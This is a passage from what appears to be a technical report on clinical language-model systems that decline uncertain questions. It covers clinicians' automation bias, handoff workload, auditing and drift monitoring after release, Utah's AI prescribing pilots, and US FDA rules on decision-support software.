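Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that a deferral didn't mean this. Another possibility is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, the clinician may think mainly about heart failure.

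Experience with decision support tools may matter too. Among clinicians who had never used one in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% after deferrals, and from 35% to 37% among those who had. The researchers didn't test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

The availability explanation applies only partly to a language model that answers one question at a time. If the model withholds its whole answer about the chest pain patient, the screen shows no other diagnosis to draw attention. But a system that scores a consultation note claim by claim could recreate the problem. If it deletes an uncertain sentence about pneumonia and keeps a confident one about heart failure, the note will look complete. Leaving a visible gap that names the topic, such as "Pneumonia: not assessed", would be safer.

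Fluent text may also influence clinicians differently from a score between 0 and 100, so these effects will probably differ in size for language models. A hospital can still test for the same pattern by counting missed conditions separately from wrong ones in its supervised trial.

### Trust in the answers that remain

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, or to overlook what it omits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from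 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

An abstaining system could build trust in the same way. It withholds answers that vary and displays answers that agree, so users see long runs of right answers. A consistent error then looks the same as the right answers before it. If abstention makes users check less, $e_{\text{shown}}$ rises even though the model is no less accurate. None of these studies measured that effect, so a supervised trial should include some cases where the displayed answer is known to be wrong. These should be written cases, not real patients.

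### What to show when the system declines

For the chest pain patient, the main options would look like this:

| Choice | What the physician sees | Tested with clinicians? |
|---|---|---|
| Decline silently | Nothing | No |
| Say that the system is unsure | "No reliable answer to this question" | In related forms, with mixed results |
| Show the competing answers | "Pulmonary embolism (6 of 10), pneumonia (3), pericarditis (1)" | Only as a ranked list without a warning |
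| Ask for missing information | "Is one leg swollen or painful?" | Only as part of routine history taking |

A system that adds suggestions to patients' records can decline silently by leaving a suggestion out, unlike one that answers typed questions, where the user is waiting for a reply. Silence risks what *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. The closest test of declining silently is the wildlife image study, in which people were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think the message made people concentrate harder.

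That result supports telling clinicians that the system is unsure, although Jabbour and colleagues found that such a message can have side effects. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a warning that left the answer visible. Seventy-two physicians worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, and it didn't compare the warning with withholding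 the answer.

Showing clinicians competing answers may help less than expected, even though doctors are used to lists of possible diagnoses and a list is more informative than a refusal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists a ranked list of five diagnoses from GPT-4. The radiologists' accuracy was only 2.5 points higher than without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They followed a wrong first-listed diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for a wrong single diagnosis. Part of this gap may come from the cases, because the model was wrong on different ones in the two formats. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

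A single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning did better, raising accuracy by 12.2 points over no help. Part of that gain came from GPT-4's higher accuracy with this method. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, while its first-listed diagnosis was right in 65%. It is not known whether reasoning helps when the model's samples disagree. In the wildlife test, showing the model's prediction on deferred images lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

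Asking for missing information makes sense when a model's answers differ because a fact is absent, but the evidence for it is indirect. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a Google system that takes a patient's history and leaves all medical advice to a physician. In 60 simulated consultations, it covered 64% of the warning signs examiners considered important, compared with 40% and 52% for two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions. But the system questioned every patient, whether or not its answers disagreed. A more useful follow-up question would be about the fact that separates the competing answers, such as whether the user wants the maximum single dose or the maximum daily dose of paracetamol.

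When a system declines to give a text answer, the most defensible default is to tell the clinician that it has no reliable answer, hide the candidate answers, and ask a follow-up question if one fact would settle the matter. The system should also explain that declining is not evidence against any diagnosis. This combination is untested.

### Ten clinician hours a day

Suppose a hospital's system receives 400 questions a day, declines 25% of them, and each declined question takes a clinician six minutes:

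$$400 \times 0.25 \times 6 \text{ minutes} = 600 \text{ minutes} = 10 \text{ hours}$$

One clinician working eight hours can clear 80 of the 100 cases. The other 20 wait until the next day, and after five days the backlog is 100 cases. Staffing exactly ten hours isn't enough either, because the number of declined cases varies and would exceed 100 on almost half of all days.

The hospital could loosen the threshold instead. In the invented table used to choose a threshold, the system declines 25% of questions when it answers only those in the first three rows. Answering those in the fourth row as well would cut the handoffs from 100 to 60 a day, or six hours of work. The system would also display 40 more answers a day, 14 of them wrong.

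Preparing the case can shorten each review. In Vedadi and colleagues' study, physicians who reviewed the system's notes and draft message spent about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a complete consultation by text. But independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in about 7% of scenarios and made it worse in 22%. A hospital that gives its reviewers a draft answer should therefore measure their error rate when they are using the draft.

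### Full queues and urgent cases

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule when experts can review only a limited number of cases. Let $h$ be the model's accuracy at a given level of agreement, and $M(b)$ the cost of adding a case when $b$ cases are already waiting, including the delay to later cases. The system should defer if

$$C_{\text{error}}(1-h) > M(b)$$

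This is the cost rule with a handoff cost that depends on the backlog. As the queue grows, the system releases answers it would have handed over when the queue was shorter, and once the queue is full, it releases all of them. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which is about moderating online posts, likewise weighs the risk of relying on the AI against the congestion each extra review causes.

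Releasing the answer when the queue is full is a poor choice for a hospital because users would get the least reliable answers at the busiest times, when high workload and time pressure make automation bias more likely. Saketos and colleagues' model has only two options, releasing the answer or sending it for review. A clinical system can also withhold the answer, display a message that no reliable answer or reviewer is available, and direct the user to whatever the hospital relied on before, such as the on-call pharmacist. The hospital can then keep the threshold set during validation even when the queue is full.

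An urgent question can't wait in an ordinary queue. With one reviewer and three cases ahead of it, a question about a suspected embolism would wait about 18 minutes for review. The system should tell the physician immediately that it has declined and offer a direct phone number. Time pressure also affects how the FDA treats such software.

Less urgent cases need a time limit. If the named reviewer hasn't opened the case by then, the software should pass it to a second named person and notify the user. If nobody is covering the queue at night, the software should display this before the user types a question, so that they don't wait for a review that won't happen until morning.

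### Habitual dismissal

Too many handoffs cause delays, and after a few weeks they may also lead reviewers to approve the model's drafts without reading them properly. In the invented table, the model's answer was right in half of the declined cases, so a reviewer who sees the draft will often find nothing to change.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system. At one medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit that causes clinicians to miss important alerts.

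Override rates are an imperfect measure of this habit. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override can also reflect a duplicate message or a justified clinical decision. A handoff also differs from an alert because it usually contains a question that someone still wants answered. Handoffs are most like alerts when the reviewer can approve a draft with one click. Asking the reviewer to answer before seeing the draft would make automatic approval harder, but it would probably add to the six minutes.

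### When the reviewer is another model

The triage system in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* sends uncertain diagnoses to a supervising agent, which is itself a language model instructed to check clinical safety. One agent questions the patient about eight features of their symptoms, such as onset, location and severity. A diagnosing agent then produces five samples for the entropy score and writes the report in a sixth run at temperature 0.

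If the entropy is above 0.5, the supervisor also receives the score and the candidate diagnoses. Its instructions are to reject a report only for safety reasons, so high entropy alone doesn't stop a diagnosis. If it rejects a report, the diagnosing agent tries again. After three rejections, the system returns no diagnosis and doesn't notify a person.

On 150 simulated patients, the full system's diagnoses included the right one in 49.3% of cases, compared with 38.0% for a single diagnosis without the symptom checklist. Part of this gain could come from pooling more guesses, as the discussion of marking explained. Adding only the checklist lowered accuracy to 32.7%. The researchers left the supervisor out of the test, so they did not measure whether sending uncertain cases to it helps.

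In the formula for the combined error rate, a diagnosis that the supervising agent approves is an answered case, and any mistake in it belongs to $e_{\text{shown}}$. The agent's review doesn't count as a handoff because the agent sees only the same conversation and can't examine the patient, telephone a relative or take professional responsibility for the decision. A second model is still worth testing as a filter for errors, especially since the physicians in Vedadi and colleagues' study made diagnoses worse more often than better.

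For a real handoff, the builder would have to send each case above the threshold to a named clinician, along with the conversation and the patient's contact details. This would be unworkable at the present threshold of 0.5. Mean entropy in the test was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, so at least 85% of cases must have been above the threshold. At 400 patients a day and six minutes per declined case, clinicians would need at least 34 hours a day.

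## Monitoring the system after release

Reviewers who handle declined cases see only the answers that the system withheld. In the earlier example of 400 questions a day, the system declines 100 and displays answers to the other 300. About 16 of the displayed answers are wrong, based on the error rates in the invented table used to choose a threshold, and nobody checks them unless a user notices a problem. The number of wrong answers displayed could double to 32 without any visible change in the reviewers' queue.

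Hospitals have the same problem when software reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software reported as normal. According to the paper, waiting for reports of harm is unlikely to be enough, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. An abstaining system needs a similar random audit of the answers it displays.

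### What to record for each case

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Time, department, type of question and patient group | Breaking results down by subgroup |
| Versions of the model, prompt, equivalence judge and document library, with the sampling settings and threshold | Linking a change in results to a change in the system |
| The question and the patient data sent with it | Finding errors in the input, such as a weight in the wrong units |
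| Every sampled answer, including refusals | Recalculating the score with a different judge or formula |
| Clusters, score, decision and displayed text | Explaining why the system answered or declined |
| The clinician's decision, the time it took, and whether the clinician saw a draft | Measuring errors and delays after a handoff |
| The auditor's mark and the patient's outcome, if known | Measuring errors among displayed answers |

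*From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* recommends keeping the model version and output for each decision. A system that samples ten answers should keep all ten, not just the one it displays. If the supplier's service returns a version name with each response, the software should store that name too, because it can differ from the one requested.

### What to measure

Coverage and the distribution of scores are available the same day and need no marking. *TRIAGE* recommends such signals for periods when the true outcomes aren't yet known. The distribution should include the share of questions on which all samples agree, since a change in that share may not show in an average.

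Only the audit measures the error rate among answered cases. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* also list how often clinicians override the software. A rise in overrides can be an early sign of errors, but a low rate is weak evidence of accuracy because users who trust the system too much rarely override it.

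A handoff turns out to be unnecessary if the answer the system withheld was right. A high share of unnecessary handoffs doesn't by itself mean the threshold is too strict, because under the cost rule, preventing one error justifies many of them. A change in the share is more informative than its level.

The team should calculate each measure by patient group and type of question. If patients with kidney failure account for 5% of displayed answers, and their error rate rises from 5% to 20% while the rate for other patients stays at 5%, the overall rate rises only to 5.75%. Differences between types of question can be even larger. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a voice-based system that completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but under 10% of those about treatment.

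### How many displayed answers to audit

Suppose the error rate among answered cases was 5% at release, and the hospital wants to know if it has risen to 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power). With $p_0 = 0.05$ and $p_1 = 0.10$, the usual approximation for a one-sided test gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.359 + 0.252}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 150$$

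The approximation is slightly optimistic because errors come in whole numbers. With 150 answers, the alarm has to go off at 13 errors to keep false alarms below 5%, and it then detects the rise 75% of the time. Auditing 170 answers, with the alarm at 14, meets both requirements.

Smaller changes take far more work:

| Error rate at release | Rate to detect | Answers to audit, approximately |
|---|---|---|
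| 5% | 10% | 150 |
| 2% | 4% | 390 |
| 1% | 2% | 790 |
| 5% | 7% | 820 |

The speed of the audit matters as well as its size. If the hospital displays 300 answers a day, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% adds 15 wrong answers daily. Auditing five answers a day takes one clinician half an hour, at six minutes each, but reaching 150 answers takes 30 days, during which users see 450 extra wrong answers. Auditing 30 a day takes three hours daily and reaches 150 in five days, after 75 extra wrong answers. A sensible compromise is to audit slowly in ordinary weeks and quickly after any known change to the system.

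The sample must be random within each group, but groups can have different sampling rates. Suppose 10% of displayed answers concern doses, and the team audits 75 dosing answers and 75 others. It finds 6 errors in the dosing answers (8%) and 3 in the others (4%). The overall error rate is then 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.4%. Dividing 9 errors by 150 answers would give 6%, which is too high because dosing answers make up half of the audit but only 10% of displayed answers.

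Auditors should work out their own answers before they see the system's, and they need time set aside to do this. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) reports that radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results in real time. Its framework instead uses language models to extract findings from radiology reports and check a commercial tool that detects bleeding in the skull. This check is possible because a radiologist has already written a report on the scan. When a system displays an answer to a drug question, there is usually no independent human answer to compare it with, and a language model that checks it may have learned the same misconception.

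### When the abstention rate falls

Suppose a supplier updates the model, and the share of questions the system declines falls from 20% to 12%. The model may know more, or it may be wrong more consistently. These invented figures are for 1,000 questions, and assume that the update changes nothing for the 800 the system already answered:

| | Before | After, if the model knows more | After, if errors are more consistent |
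|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Answered | 800 | 880 | 880 |
| Wrong among the 80 newly answered | – | 4 | 48 |
| Wrong among all answered | 40 | 44 | 88 |
| Error rate among answered cases | 5% | 5% | 10% |

In the radiology study, GPT-4.1 declined fewer questions than GPT-4o and was slightly more accurate across all questions, but a larger share of its displayed answers were wrong.

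To tell the explanations apart, the team can compare the versions on a fixed set of labelled questions and then audit live answers:

1. Run the old and new versions on the fixed set with the same judge, prompt and threshold. If the new version doesn't decline fewer of these questions, the fall in live use probably comes from a change in the questions or the judge.
2. If the judge changed too, regroup the stored answers with the old judge and the new one. A fall in scores on the same answers comes from the judge.
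3. Mark the questions that the old version declined and the new one answers. Mostly right answers suggest that the model knows more, while many wrong ones suggest consistent errors.
4. Audit about 150 random live answers from after the update, because live questions may differ from the fixed set.

The third step also needs to check for answers that used to be right and that the update has made wrong. Suppose the fixed set has 500 questions. On 15 of them, the system now displays a wrong answer where it previously displayed a right one or declined, and on 3 the reverse happened. If both kinds of change were equally likely, 15 or more of the 18 changes would be for the worse only 0.4% of the time. Testing both versions on the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive than using a separate sample of 500 for each.

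### Causes of drift

Performance can change even if the supplier does nothing. This is called drift, and some causes leave no trace in the disagreement score.

| Change | Example | Effect on the score | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The hospital opens a children's ward | May rise if the questions are less familiar | Coverage and audited errors by patient group |
| Guidelines | New advice against starting daily aspirin | Often none, because the model repeats the old advice | Audit against current guidelines |
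| Record format | Weights start arriving in pounds without a unit | Often none, because every sample uses the same number | Checks on the range of input values |
| Supplier update | A new model version or sampling default | Can rise or fall | Fixed test set |
| Equivalence judge | A new version merges more answers | Falls, although the answers are the same | Regrouping stored answers |

Developers train a traditional clinical model for one task on one population, so its performance falls as patients change. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* argues that monitoring designed around this expected decline is poorly suited to language models. In an abstaining system, however, the threshold can still go out of date because the team chose it using cases from the hospital's patients, even if the developers never trained the language model on those patients.

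### Control charts and scheduled reruns

A control chart plots a measure over time with limits that show how much it would vary by chance. For a daily abstention rate with a baseline of 20% and 400 questions a day, the conventional limits are three standard deviations either side:

$$0.20 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{400}} = 0.20 \pm 0.06$$

A daily rate of 12% is below the lower limit of 14%, so the chart would probably show the supplier's update within a day. Real rates vary more than the formula assumes, because questions arrive in clusters and weekends differ from weekdays, so the team should check the limits against several weeks of ordinary data.

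Without limits, noise is easy to mistake for drift. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use and ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between quarters of that period. Whether that variation can be distinguished from noise depends on how many cases each quarter contained.

An alarm threshold of three standard deviations is too high for the audit. With 150 answers and a baseline error rate of 5%, the alarm would go off only at 16 or more errors, and more than half of audits would miss a rise to 10%. A threshold of 13 errors is better, although monthly audits would then have about a 38% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

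A cumulative sum chart uses each audited answer as it arrives, without waiting for the month to end. To detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, the chart adds $\ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69$ to a running total for each wrong answer and subtracts $\ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054$ for each right one, never letting the total fall below zero. About 13 right answers cancel one error, so several errors close together raise the total quickly. The team chooses the alarm level by simulating how often the alarm would go off if the error rate had not changed.

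The hospital also needs to rerun its fixed test set on a schedule, as the diabetes review recommends, and keep the questions out of the supplier's training data. A clinician has to update the reference answers when guidelines change, or outdated advice will be scored as correct. Between full reruns, the software can run a few dozen fixed questions through the model every day. The most useful questions are those whose sampled answers usually disagree. If the sotorasib answers usually split seven to three, a small change in the model can shift that split, but the same change might not show up on a question where all ten answers match.

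### Tightening the threshold, rolling back and stopping

Someone has to be responsible for acting on these signals. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024, and most of those lacked continuous drift detection. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends a clear owner and "stop rules". *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes the developer responsible for tracking drift and stability, and the organisation using the product responsible for checking its safety in the clinical workflow. A hospital can include this division in its purchase contract, along with advance notice of updates. Regulators haven't settled the details. The FDA asked for comments on what should trigger a reassessment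 (Malek, 2025, *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*), and the diabetes review found no drift measures for free-text output in European rules.

*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* describes a stepwise response for prediction models when a measure crosses a preset limit. The first step is to adjust the curve that converts a score into a probability, and retraining comes later. The equivalent for an abstaining system is to re-estimate the error rate at each score and lower the threshold so that the system declines more. This does not help with consistent errors, so if an update has made them more common, the team should return to the previous version.

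A practical set of rules might be:

- If a displayed answer could have caused severe harm, stop answering that type of question the same day and search the log for similar cases.
- If the abstention rate crosses a control limit in either direction, rerun the fixed test set and speed up the audit.
- If the audit reaches its alarm level, have a clinician approve every answer before users see it, and audit another 150 to find out whether the alarm was false.
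- If the rise is real and began with an update, restore the previous version. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, switch the system off and send users to the on-call pharmacist.
- Raise the threshold, so that the system answers more, only after new labelled cases show that the extra answers are accurate enough.

A system that relies only on agreement should stop displaying answers if audits show that even its unanimous answers are wrong more often than the cost rule allows.

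### Staged review in Utah

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. ABC News, in *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), describes three stages of human review:

| Patients | Review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
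| Up to 500 | The system prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports weekly sampling in the last stage, but the state regulator's account also mentions monthly sampling. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

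In the Utah pilot, fixed rules block or escalate patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne, among others, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The public description doesn't mention disagreement among sampled answers. The pilot is still a useful model for an abstaining system, because its last stage includes a sample of ordinary prescriptions as well as the escalated ones. A severe adverse event pauses autonomous prescribing and brings back physician review of every prescription. The state also requires companies to treat an escalation as the tool working correctly, and writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less.

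The samples are small for detecting a change. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%. In the last stage, if 500 patients each get one prescription a month, the 10% sample is 50 prescriptions a month, so it would take three months to collect 150. Automation bias could also inflate the agreement rate if physicians see the system's recommendation before making their own judgment.

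Public monitoring reports on clinical language models in use are rare, but Utah has published one on an earlier pilot of Doctronic's system, which renews existing prescriptions. Under the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every renewal before it is issued for the first 250 patients, review every renewal after it is issued for the next 1,000, and then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company must report agreement rates separately for requests the system accepted and requests it denied, so good results in one group can't obscure errors in the other. The first stage originally required 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medicines.

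About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Where the system and clinicians had disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so the report provides little evidence of how the system performs without them. It also doesn't give the number of prescriptions. Even 250 prescriptions without a serious incident would leave an upper bound of 1.2% on the true rate of such incidents.

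## United States requirements for clinical decision-support software

Before a US hospital pharmacy uses a system that answers drug questions, someone has to decide whether the software is a medical device. If it is, the manufacturer must by law validate it, label it and control changes to it. Otherwise, the hospital and its supplier decide how much testing to do.

### The four criteria

Software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease is normally a device. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision support for clinicians by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

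1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
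4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), concluded that the January revision kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA made more than minor changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual.

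Software that analyses medical images, signals or genetic sequences is a device, so the radiology systems tested with GPT-4o are devices. Software that reads a patient's raw variant file to recommend a cancer drug is also a device, but software in which a clinician enters the result of an FDA-authorised mutation test can fall outside the definition.

A language model may have difficulty meeting the criterion on medical information. The FDA expects sources such as guidelines and published studies to be independently verified as accurate and complete. In one of its examples, software that drafts a radiology report becomes a device if its diagnostic recommendation uses information that nobody can trace to accepted sources. A model that answers without retrieving sources could have the same problem. A system that retrieves passages from a maintained library and cites them is more likely to meet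 the criterion.

Applied to functions like those discussed earlier, the guidance suggests these results:

| Function | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a pharmacist how to use a drug for a patient's recorded disease, following the approved label | Not a device, if the pharmacist can review the basis | Reference information from an accepted source |
| Lists drug options for high blood pressure for a doctor | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | Gives options |
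| Answers questions about a CT scan | Device | Analyses an image |
| Suggests a diagnosis for the emergency patient with chest pain | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Tells a patient how much insulin to take | Device | The user is a patient |

One product can contain both device and non-device functions, so a team has to assess each function separately.

### One answer or several

The FDA interprets "recommendations" as options for a clinician to consider, such as a ranked or unranked list of treatments. Software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment fails this criterion. This is a problem for an abstaining system, which typically displays a single answer when its samples agree.

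Under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA doesn't plan to enforce the device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion) for software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, and software that gives one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. This is weaker protection than the exclusion in the Act, because the FDA can change its enforcement policy without a change in the law.

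Ten matching answers from a model don't show that only one option is appropriate. In Chandak and colleagues' study of clinical dilemmas, models usually gave the same recommendation all ten times, although physicians were often divided. A team that relies on enforcement discretion would need clinical evidence, such as a guideline recommending a single treatment. Showing several options fits the criterion more easily, but clinicians can also over-rely on a ranked list, as the radiologists in one experiment did.

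### Urgent decisions and patients as users

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the independent-review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action. Software that analyses a patient's record and raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device.

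The same calculation can be regulated differently depending on how soon the predicted event would occur. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can qualify for enforcement discretion, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device. A pharmacy system that accepts questions from every ward will receive some urgent ones. To keep it outside the device rules, its makers should exclude urgent questions from the intended use and build that limit into the software, for example by showing the on-call pharmacist's number instead of an answer.

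Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is also a device, however well it explains the recommendations. The triage system that interviewed simulated patients would be a device if it gave its diagnosis to the patient. The FDA does not enforce the device requirements for some low-risk functions, under separate policies.

### What a clinician needs to review an answer

The FDA makes four main recommendations for meeting the independent-review criterion. A disagreement score helps with only some of them:

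| FDA recommendation | What a pharmacy system could provide | Does a disagreement score help? |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose, the intended user and the patients covered | "For pharmacists; non-urgent questions about adult inpatients" | No |
| Identify the inputs, how to obtain them and their required quality | "Weight in kilograms, measured during this admission" | No |
| Describe the algorithm's development and validation in plain language | The method, the data behind it, and test results by type of question and patient group | Yes, if the team reports coverage and the error rate at each score |
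| Show relevant patient information, including what is known and unknown | The values used, any missing results, and how the patient matches the cited guideline | Only if the system finds out why the answers differ |

Suppose a language model gives ten answers about a drug dose, and they split six to four because the record contains no kidney test. The message "No kidney function result; the dose depends on it" gives the pharmacist something to check, unlike "Entropy 0.67". It also matches the FDA's recommendation to point out missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

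A low score is even less informative. In the paracetamol example, all ten answers agreed because each was based on the wrong weight for the child. Showing the recorded weight beside the child's age would give the user a chance to notice the mistake, but a score of 0 would probably discourage them from looking.

The FDA's examples of failure involve missing explanations rather than missing uncertainty scores. One program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, lists follow-up options after a mammogram and comes with a summary of its performance. It is still a device because clinicians don't get enough detail about the inputs, the independence of the development and validation data, or the variables that influenced the recommendation. Another program, which ranks depression treatments using clinical studies, fails because users can't get the full study reports or see which studies best match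 the patient.

A language model's ten samples don't supply any of that information. Even if all ten cite the same guideline, the software has to check that the guideline exists, is current and supports the answer. It also has to present the result briefly, since the FDA warns against information overload. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation.

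### Why abstention does not change device status

The four criteria apply to what the software is intended to do, and abstention changes only how often the software does it. A radiology system that declines nearly every question about CT scans is still intended to analyse images. A system that tells patients what dose to take is a device even if it refers half of them to a doctor instead of answering.

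Handing declined cases to a clinician doesn't satisfy the independent-review criterion, because the criterion concerns the recommendations the software displays, and a handoff adds human review only when the software displays none. Abstention could make the criterion harder to meet, since a notice such as "answers appear only when the system is confident" would encourage users to rely on any answer that appears.

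The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, asked the FDA to clarify that neither the use of generative AI nor the presence of safeguards should by itself decide whether software is a device. On that view, adding an abstention threshold would not by itself make software a device or exempt it from being one.

### Law and recommendation

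The FDA's guidance documents can look like rules, but only the statute and the regulations bind a manufacturer:

| Document | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Section 520(o)(1)(E), with the four criteria | Federal statute | Binding |
| Section 515C, on plans for pre-approved changes | Federal statute | Binding |
| Title 21 regulations on labelling, adverse events, registration and quality systems | In force, with quality system changes due in February 2026 | Binding for device manufacturers |
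| *Clinical Decision Support Software* | Final guidance, 29 January 2026 | Recommendation |
| Guidance on change plans for AI-enabled devices | Final guidance, August 2025 | Recommendation |
| *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* | Final guidance, 2023, replacing a 2005 document | Recommendation |
| Discussion paper on generative AI devices | Request for feedback, 18 August 2026 | None |

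In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something but doesn't require it. A developer can therefore explain the software's recommendation differently from how the FDA suggests, but clinicians must still be able to review its basis independently, because the Act makes that a condition of the exclusion.

### What the manufacturer of a device has to validate

When the FDA clears a device, its letter to the manufacturer lists the main continuing duties. The FDA (2025) sent one to UpDoc, whose app gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. The duties include design controls, corrective action when something goes wrong, truthful labelling and adverse event reports. UpDoc also has to review, approve and document design changes, even those that don't need FDA review. Clearance doesn't mean the FDA has found that the company complies with all these rules.

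The letter refers to the quality system regulation, Part 820, as it stood in December 2025. The FDA had already decided to base Part 820 on the international standard ISO 13485 from 2 February 2026, so teams should work from the current text, not the section numbers in the letter. Both versions include design validation.

**Design controls** require the manufacturer to turn users' needs into written requirements and test the product against both. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, while validation checks that the product works for its intended users and use. Suppose the pharmacy system is specified to decline when entropy is above 0.6. Verification could confirm that it calculates 0.90 for a six-three-one split and declines. The system would still fail validation if too many of its unanimous answers were wrong. Since the threshold, equivalence judge and handoff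 queue all affect what the pharmacist sees, validation has to cover the whole system, not just the language model.

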